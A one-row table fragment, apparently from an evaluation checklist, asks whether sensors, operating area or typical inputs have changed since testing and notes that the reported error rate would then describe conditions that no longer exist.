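| Have the sensors, operating area or typical inputs changed since the test? | The error rate in the report describes conditions that no longer exist. |
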